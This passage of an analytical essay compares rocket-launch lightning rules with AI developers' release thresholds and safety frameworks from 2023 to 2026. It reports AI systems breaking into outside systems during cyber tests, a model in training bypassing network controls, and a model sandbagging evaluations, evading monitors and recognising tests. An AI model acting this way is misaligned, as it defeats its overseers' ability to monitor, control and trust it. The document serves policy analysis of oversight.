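Even the generous total leaves room for a risk 15 times the target. At 200 launches a year, reaching 30,000 would take 150 years.

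None of the first 25 Shuttle launches triggered lightning, even though NASA was then granting an average of two waivers of its launch limits per flight. That did not show that the waivers were harmless, because 25 launches were too few to rule out a risk of one strike in ten launches.

It is also hard to tell how much of the record since 1987 is due to the new rules. Two American rockets are known to have triggered lightning between 1969 and 1987, and a third may have done so, during a period with several hundred launches. The period begins and ends with a strike, which makes the rate look higher than it probably was. Suppose that the true rate was one strike in 500 launches. If the new rules had changed nothing, the chance of no strikes in 540 launches would still be

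e^(−540/500) ≈ 0.34, or 34 per cent.

If the risk of a strike were one in 500 per launch, the chance of 2,000 launches without one would be only about 2 per cent. Such a record would therefore be good evidence that the risk had fallen below one in 500, though better training and instruments would explain part of the drop.

The same assumed rate suggests that the rules are worth the cost of the scrubs they cause. Of the four rockets in these cases, counting the doubtful Atlas and the Soyuz, one was lost. If the rules prevented one strike in 500 launches, and a quarter of strikes destroyed the rocket, they would prevent one loss in 2,000 launches. That is a little better than the break-even rate of one in 3,200, but both the strike rate and the share of strikes that destroy the rocket are very uncertain.

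Most launches also reveal little about whether the limits are in the right place. A rocket that climbs through a clear sky would be safe with no lightning rules at all. Only flights through or near clouds that the rules barely allow can test the limits. If 5 per cent of the 2,000 launches were of that kind, the relevant number would be 100, and the upper limit on the risk for those flights would be

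3 ÷ 100 = 3 per cent.

The number of useful flights could be far smaller for a single exception, such as the one for anvils with weak radar echoes. Fontenot also noticed some customers choosing evening or early-morning launches, which avoid Florida's stormy afternoons. Such choices make launches safer on average, but they add flights to the record without testing the limits of the rules.

### Why a scrub cannot reveal a false alarm

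After the Demo-2 scrub, Bridenstine said, "We made the right decision." The rules did require a scrub, but nobody can know whether the Falcon 9 would have triggered lightning. The team can observe what happens when a rocket launches through a permitted cloud, but not what would have happened had a scrubbed rocket launched, so even hundreds of scrubs would not show how many had been necessary.

The evidence of danger was stronger on 27 May 2020, when Demo-2 was scrubbed, than in many other scrubs. Fontenot described a nearby flash and an anvil attached to its parent storm, and field mills were detecting strong fields at the ground, although Bridenstine said there "wasn't really a lightning storm" (quoted in AccuWeather's *Historic SpaceX launch delayed due to bad weather*). A violation of the thick-cloud rule alone is much weaker evidence of danger, since Roeder and McNamara put that rule's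 false-alarm rate at up to 90 per cent. Even for Demo-2, the ground readings did not establish how strong the field was along the flight path.

To estimate a false-alarm rate, researchers need to measure electric fields inside clouds that the rules forbid rockets to enter. Suppose an aircraft flies through 50 such clouds and finds fields above the Lightning Advisory Panel's 3 kV/m threshold in ten of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is then 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. If a rocket needs 6 kV/m to trigger lightning and only two of the clouds exceed that, the rate is 96 per cent. The estimate also depends on which clouds researchers choose, because the easiest clouds to study may differ from those that stop launches.

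Measuring the electric field aloft directly during every countdown would avoid this problem, but Roeder and McNamara warned that a poorly calibrated field mill on an aircraft could lead a team to launch in dangerous conditions. The squadron and Kennedy Space Center had asked for proposals for a sensor that could measure fields aloft from a distance, but had received no workable proposal.

Planners also need to know how often each rule stops launches. In *The Impact of Triboelectrification on the Ares I-X Launch*, Winters, Roberts and McGrath explain that ordinary ground weather observations are not enough to reconstruct past violations. The 45th Weather Squadron was working with the Naval Postgraduate School to build a record of violations from existing weather databases. Roeder and McNamara had proposed using such a record to find small changes in the limits that would allow many more launches.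 It could identify the most valuable rule to relax, but determining whether relaxing that rule was safe would require electric field measurements.

### Hardening a rocket or avoiding the cloud

The Space Shuttle was meant to withstand lightning, and in 1973 NASA issued a standard for protecting it. But NASA then waived so many of the requirements that the standard lost its practical force, as McCollum and colleagues recount. Some waivers reflected choices that were hard to reverse, such as putting foam insulation on the outside of the external fuel tank, where a strike could have knocked pieces off. Other requirements could have been met with modest extra work. The solid rocket boosters had wiring much better suited to meeting the standard, but the programme chose not to test them. NASA therefore relied on the launch rules to protect the Shuttle in flight.

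NASA took the opposite approach with Constellation, the programme meant to succeed the Shuttle, and required its vehicles to operate in 95 per cent of weather conditions and to keep working during and after a lightning strike. The design for its Ares I crew rocket called for a conductive outer skin with electrically connected joints, so that most of the current would stay outside. Shielded cables would protect the electronics, which also had to work normally during surges of about twice the voltage engineers expected from lightning (a margin of 6 decibels).

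Hardening also protects a rocket before launch, when it cannot avoid a passing storm. After lightning near the pad, engineers may need many hours to retest the electronics. If they have to return the rocket to its assembly building, they can lose days. McCollum and colleagues thought avoidance alone could not meet Constellation's need for frequent launch opportunities and long stays on the pad.

NASA cancelled Constellation before it could test the design in service on Ares I. The weather limits for its later Moon rocket still ruled out thunderstorms, lightning and certain clouds for Artemis II, which NASA planned to launch on 1 April 2026, according to FOX Weather's *How lightning striking Apollo 12 forever changed NASA's launch weather policies*.

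A hardened rocket would need to be extremely reliable to fly through every cloud that the rules now forbid. Suppose that one in five of those clouds would cause a strike, and that operators accepted one loss in 10,000 flights through them. The chance that a strike destroyed the rocket could then be no higher than

0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

Confirming that from flight experience alone would take about 6,000 strikes without a loss, so engineers would have to rely on laboratory tests and analysis. Aircraft manufacturers already work this way. In the United States, they must show that a failure of any system needed for safe flight is less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Constellation adopted many of the same test methods, but rockets make far fewer flights, so a mistake in the analysis is less likely to be discovered in flight.

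Hardening a rocket against lightning also adds weight, which reduces its payload. If the lightning rules cost $50,000 per launch in scrubs and it costs $10,000 to put a kilogram into orbit, eliminating all those scrubs would pay for only 5 kg of lost payload. Hardening makes more sense when a mission has few launch opportunities, when a rocket must spend a long time on the pad, or when a military customer cannot wait for the weather. For an ordinary satellite launch that can wait a day, avoiding lightning is usually cheaper and easier to justify.

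Hardening a rocket against a specific hazard can still prevent a scrub, as Constellation's test rocket, Ares I-X, showed on 27 October 2009. High, thin clouds caused a scrub that day under the triboelectrification rule, which protects rockets from charging by ice particles. Winters and colleagues report that this was the first such scrub in Florida for more than a decade. The rocket's metal parts were connected well enough to withstand a direct strike on the pad, but some outer materials did not conduct charge as well as the rule required.

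The Shuttle had met that requirement, so NASA had dropped the rule from the Shuttle's launch criteria in 1988. The Ares I-X team started from those criteria, but its designers had not been required to prevent this kind of charging. An analysis for April to June found that adding the rule would raise the chance of a weather violation by at most 4.5 percentage points, but the launch slipped to October. When the countdown began, engineers were still trying to show that the rocket was safe. It launched on 28 October only after a gap in the clouds moved over the pad.

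Roeder and McNamara had reported a few years earlier that every space launch vehicle at the Cape was exempt from the triboelectrification rule through treatment or analysis. The rules for anvils and thick clouds have no such exemption for hardened rockets, so operators of those rockets would have to justify an alternative limit.

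## AI release thresholds from 2023 to 2026 compared with the lightning rules

Launch agencies set weather limits before the countdown to avoid arguing about them during it. Since 2023, AI developers have tried to set similar limits for releasing their models. A release threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer promises certain safeguards or limits on release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy built on such thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December. Both companies have since revised their policies, and in 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest cybersecurity level to a model for the first time.

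### How a release threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help;
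- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. It must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

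Anthropic's policy originally tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

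The thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, but testers can observe only what it does on the tasks they set. A high score on a test of known software flaws suggests that a model could attack real systems, much as a strong radar echo suggests that a cloud holds charge. In both cases the decision depends on how reliably the measurement indicates danger.

### What the companies changed

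Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its policy on a public page, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) gives reasons for most of the changes. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI published a trial version of its own policy in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The table groups the main changes by effect, though some could fit more than one category.

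| Version | Change | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Tightened | Fast progress could outrun Anthropic's ability to assess risks |
| | Threshold for self-replication becomes a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing | Relaxed | The capabilities first considered do not call for ASL-3 |
| | An argument that the model is far enough below a threshold replaces fixed tests | Redefined | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
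| | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | Relaxed | The shorter interval led to rushed testing |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightened | To clarify when models need more than ASL-3 |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Relaxed | The relevant threats depend little on theft by insiders |
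| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Separate judgements of capability and safeguards replace a single score | Redefined | Stronger models need more planning of safeguards |
| | Safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use | Tightened | A model that evades controls could hide other risks |
| | Self-replication moves to a list of topics for research | Relaxed | The threat is not yet well enough understood |
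| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Relaxed | One company's pause may not reduce the overall risk |
| | Public Risk Reports every three to six months | Tightened | To make Anthropic's decisions easier to examine |
| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | New wording for the AI research threshold | Redefined | Earlier wording was ambiguous |
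| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Redefined | To match the threat more closely |

Anthropic made few of these changes because of new measurements. Its reasons are mostly lessons from using the policy, or arguments about which threats matter. The launch ranges, by contrast, changed the definition of a cloud's edge from 10 to 0 dBZ because an aircraft had measured dangerous electric fields beyond the old edge.

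The two groups also treated safety margins differently. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a dangerous threshold. Version 2.0 replaced the number with informal estimates because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one. The Lightning Advisory Panel also lacked the data to justify an exact margin, and for that reason it built a factor of two into its 3 kV/m threshold. Removing an unsupported number reflects what is known more accurately, but it also makes the rule easier to satisfy.

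Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing it. In October 2024 it disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and said the extra time had improved them. That is plausible, and three days probably made no difference to safety. But doubling the interval allows for a much longer delay than three days, and Anthropic did not report any comparison of tests done at the two intervals.

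Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to its models, and under it those safeguards no longer had to stop one group of attackers. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to get round a model's restrictions than to steal the model. That may be right, and few employees could carry out such a theft, but the change still made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply. NASA also launched Ares I-X four days after the agencies approved new lightning rules, but those rules drew on flights made eight years earlier.

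The AI research threshold has proved especially hard to write. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 chose the pace of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace means making two years of that progress in one, or

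9 × 9 = 81 times.

Version 3.4 addressed another ambiguity. Suppose that AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Progress would continue at its old rate, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because that trend might well continue rather than accelerate. But the pace could double with little warning as soon as the shortage ended. A model could also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

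OpenAI's revision was more structural. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could further develop only those that scored "high" or below. Under the second version, the company first assesses a model's capability and then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure clearer but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. The launch ranges had at least a numerical target, one strike in 10,000 launches, so the panel could find that its own estimate for anvil clouds did not meet it.

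### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The earlier pledge applied regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic (2026) said that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling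 this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of implementing the highest safeguards. It quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies.

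Ambiguity alone is a poor reason to drop the pledge, because under a "Prove It's Safe" rule a developer in doubt about a threshold should apply stronger safeguards, as Anthropic had done in such cases. Anthropic's main argument for dropping it is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

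But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic tried to address this problem with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a model able to automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make that argument, it will also delay until its own precautions match theirs.

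Under the lightning rules, a launch operator needs clear and convincing evidence to proceed, whereas Anthropic needs evidence about its competitors before these commitments oblige it to stop. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to know whether the conditions apply. It remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so. It also requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, to approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the risks other developers already pose.

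*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. It welcomed the new reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

In 1988, the National Research Council similarly feared that launch directors would waive lightning rules that were too strict. The ranges, however, came to apply the same rules to every operator, so none could gain an advantage by launching through a cloud that its competitors had to avoid. Anthropic wants outside bodies to judge all leading developers by similar standards, but it gave up its unconditional pledge before any such system existed.

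### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was then developing a different model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

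Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. When the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Like the lightning rules, this procedure places the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

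On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a test of its ability to attack known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

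OpenAI said in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with other defenders to get access later. When tested with requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations.

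The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI never announced a complete halt. Some Astra work continued under the new controls in August, when the company still described Critical capability as a possibility. By the time OpenAI confirmed the level, it also considered the safeguards adequate, so by its own account Astra was never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially insufficient. OpenAI could reply that the controls it introduced from 7 August were the specification the framework required. Under the lightning rules, though, a launch must stop if a violation cannot be ruled out, and the same standard would have required OpenAI to halt development from that date.

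OpenAI also worked out much of what a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release. It had little choice, because the 2025 framework had not set that standard. This carries the same risk as revising a weather rule during a countdown, because the people who decide what counts as safe know which answer will let them proceed. The new safeguards caused real delays, but those delays do not show that a group with no interest in the release would have found the safeguards sufficient.

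OpenAI instead held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, whereas its 2025 framework sets thresholds by capability. A review of behaviour can therefore stop a model that has crossed no new capability threshold, much as the Good Sense Rule stops a launch for a hazard that no written criterion covers.

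OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days that autumn for another reason, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 20 September, a model in training had exploited a configuration error to get round network controls and gain limited internet access.

### The two systems side by side

Developers and researchers have compared AI policies with those in other safety-critical industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examined safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats such arguments as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each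 level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The table's comparison with lightning rules does not come from any of these works.

| | Lightning rules | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Cloud type, temperature, distance, radar echo and surface field, as substitutes for the field aloft | Ability to help make weapons, automate research or carry out sabotage, inferred from tests | Capability in three areas, inferred from tests and expert assessment |
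| Burden of proof | On the operator, to show that the weather breaks no rule | A strong argument for safety, but binding only under certain competitive conditions | On OpenAI, to satisfy itself that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Who may revise | A scientific panel recommends; launch and safety agencies approve | Chief executive and a designated safety officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | An internal advisory group recommends; a board committee oversees leadership's decisions |
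| Published rationale | Yes, since 2010, with some delay | Yes, in a changelog and posts | Yes, in the framework and posts |
| Common rules across operators | One set at the federal ranges; a related FAA version | None; Anthropic recommends them | None; OpenAI has proposed shared limits |
| Timing of revisions | Between launches | Mostly between releases, some as models neared a threshold | Critical safeguards developed while Astra waited |
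| Cost of delay | About $150,000 to more than $1 million per scrub in the mid-2000s | Lost time against competitors | Lost time against competitors, and more computing for monitoring |

The largest difference is who decides. No launch company can rewrite the lightning rules by itself, but an AI developer chooses its own threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the result, even though it loses money if the threshold is strict. Such internal checks also depend on the people who run them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times described OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks as disbanded in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

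The AI companies do better at publishing their reasons. Launch operators waited 22 years after the Heritage report for another formal rationale, whereas Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Readers can therefore learn that Anthropic dropped a safety buffer, and why.

So far, laws have standardized disclosure more than the thresholds themselves. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish their own frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

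OpenAI later proposed limits closer to common launch rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's leaders suggested shared capability limits that the industry could raise as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this requirement.

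OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words (or parts of words) probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n].

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower value means better prediction. The measure is simple and continuous, like radar reflectivity, but it has similar weaknesses as a substitute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. VAHIRR also varied from one radar to another, but the lightning panel could check VAHIRR's replacement against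 electric fields measured inside clouds, whereas nobody has comparable measurements linking perplexity to harm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a cloud, whose charge does not change because a field mill is measuring it, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when told to, and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks that OpenAI had asked it to perform. These results show what Astra can do under instruction, and in ordinary alignment tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found Astra substantially more likely than Sol to recognise that it was being evaluated.

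Good test results are harder to interpret if a model can recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI placed tempting targets around very difficult cyber tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the problem. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. Astra's result could reflect better alignment or better recognition of a test. A low field-mill reading can also mislead, but scientists can study why without their experiments changing how clouds behave.

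People who misuse models adapt too. Suppose that each attempt to trick Astra succeeds independently with the 8.5 per cent probability implied by its refusal rate. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets past the model is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent.

This shows why a failure rate that seems low can matter when an attacker can keep trying. It does not estimate actual misuse, because OpenAI has further layers that can stop a request, and real attempts are neither independent nor a random sample.

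Launches also repeat in a way that model releases do not. Rockets and clouds vary, but fields measured in Florida anvils in 2000 and 2001 still say something about anvils today. A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so earlier safe releases provide only limited evidence. Testers can run one model many times, but deployment can quickly exceed the number of tests. OpenAI's alignment simulation used more than 54,000 tasks. If a particular serious failure had never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability would be about 3 ÷ 54,000, or one in 18,000. At ten million similar tasks a day, that would still allow up to

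10,000,000 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 560 failures a day.

The possible loss is also of another size. Atlas-Centaur 67 and its satellite cost $161 million. Treating every lightning strike as a total loss, the ranges' target of one in 10,000 corresponds to an expected loss of $16,100 per launch. For an AI disaster costing $100 billion, which is below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the probability that gives the same expected loss is

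$16,100 ÷ $100 billion ≈ 1.6 in 10 million.

Confirming that from experience alone would take about 19 million releases without a disaster. Even this calculation understates the difference, because money is a poor measure of thousands of deaths, and the people harmed may have had no part in the decision. A model's benefits could be large enough to justify more risk, but the risk would still be just as hard to measure.

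Scrubbing a launch keeps the rocket out of the cloud, but withholding a model from the public does not remove every danger. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, and the September network escape during training. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for such cases, so OpenAI now requires a safety review at each stage of development.

### Procedure without the statistics

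These differences rule out applying the panel's numbers, or its confidence in them, to AI release thresholds. They are a weaker objection to using its procedures, many of which were in place before good statistics were available. In 1988 the ranges set limits in advance from few measurements, then corrected some of those limits as evidence came in.

An AI developer could likewise set the evidence it needs for release before it sees a model's results. It could treat an inconclusive test as a failure to show safety, and publish unfavourable results along with favourable ones. OpenAI published an unfavourable result when it reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. NASA's standard goes further and requires operators to accept unfavourable readings. A developer that relaxed a threshold could apply the change only to later models, so that a model already awaiting release would still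 have to meet the old one. An urgent discovery might justify applying a stricter threshold immediately, even to a model already awaiting release, just as the ranges immediately moved the cloud edge outward.

The lightning rules improved because aircraft could detect strong electric fields where the rules assumed weak ones. If an AI model can hide a dangerous ability, developers may follow every step of a procedure and still revise a threshold on false evidence. They need tests that the model cannot easily recognise, methods that do not rely on its stated reasoning, and evaluators who can publish unwelcome results.

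OpenAI took a step in that direction in November 2026, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will get access to internal resources such as training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. The news came the same week California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

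The AI evaluator Apollo plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The evaluators can report on OpenAI's safeguards, but the agreements do not give them the Lightning Advisory Panel's role of recommending common limits for every operator.
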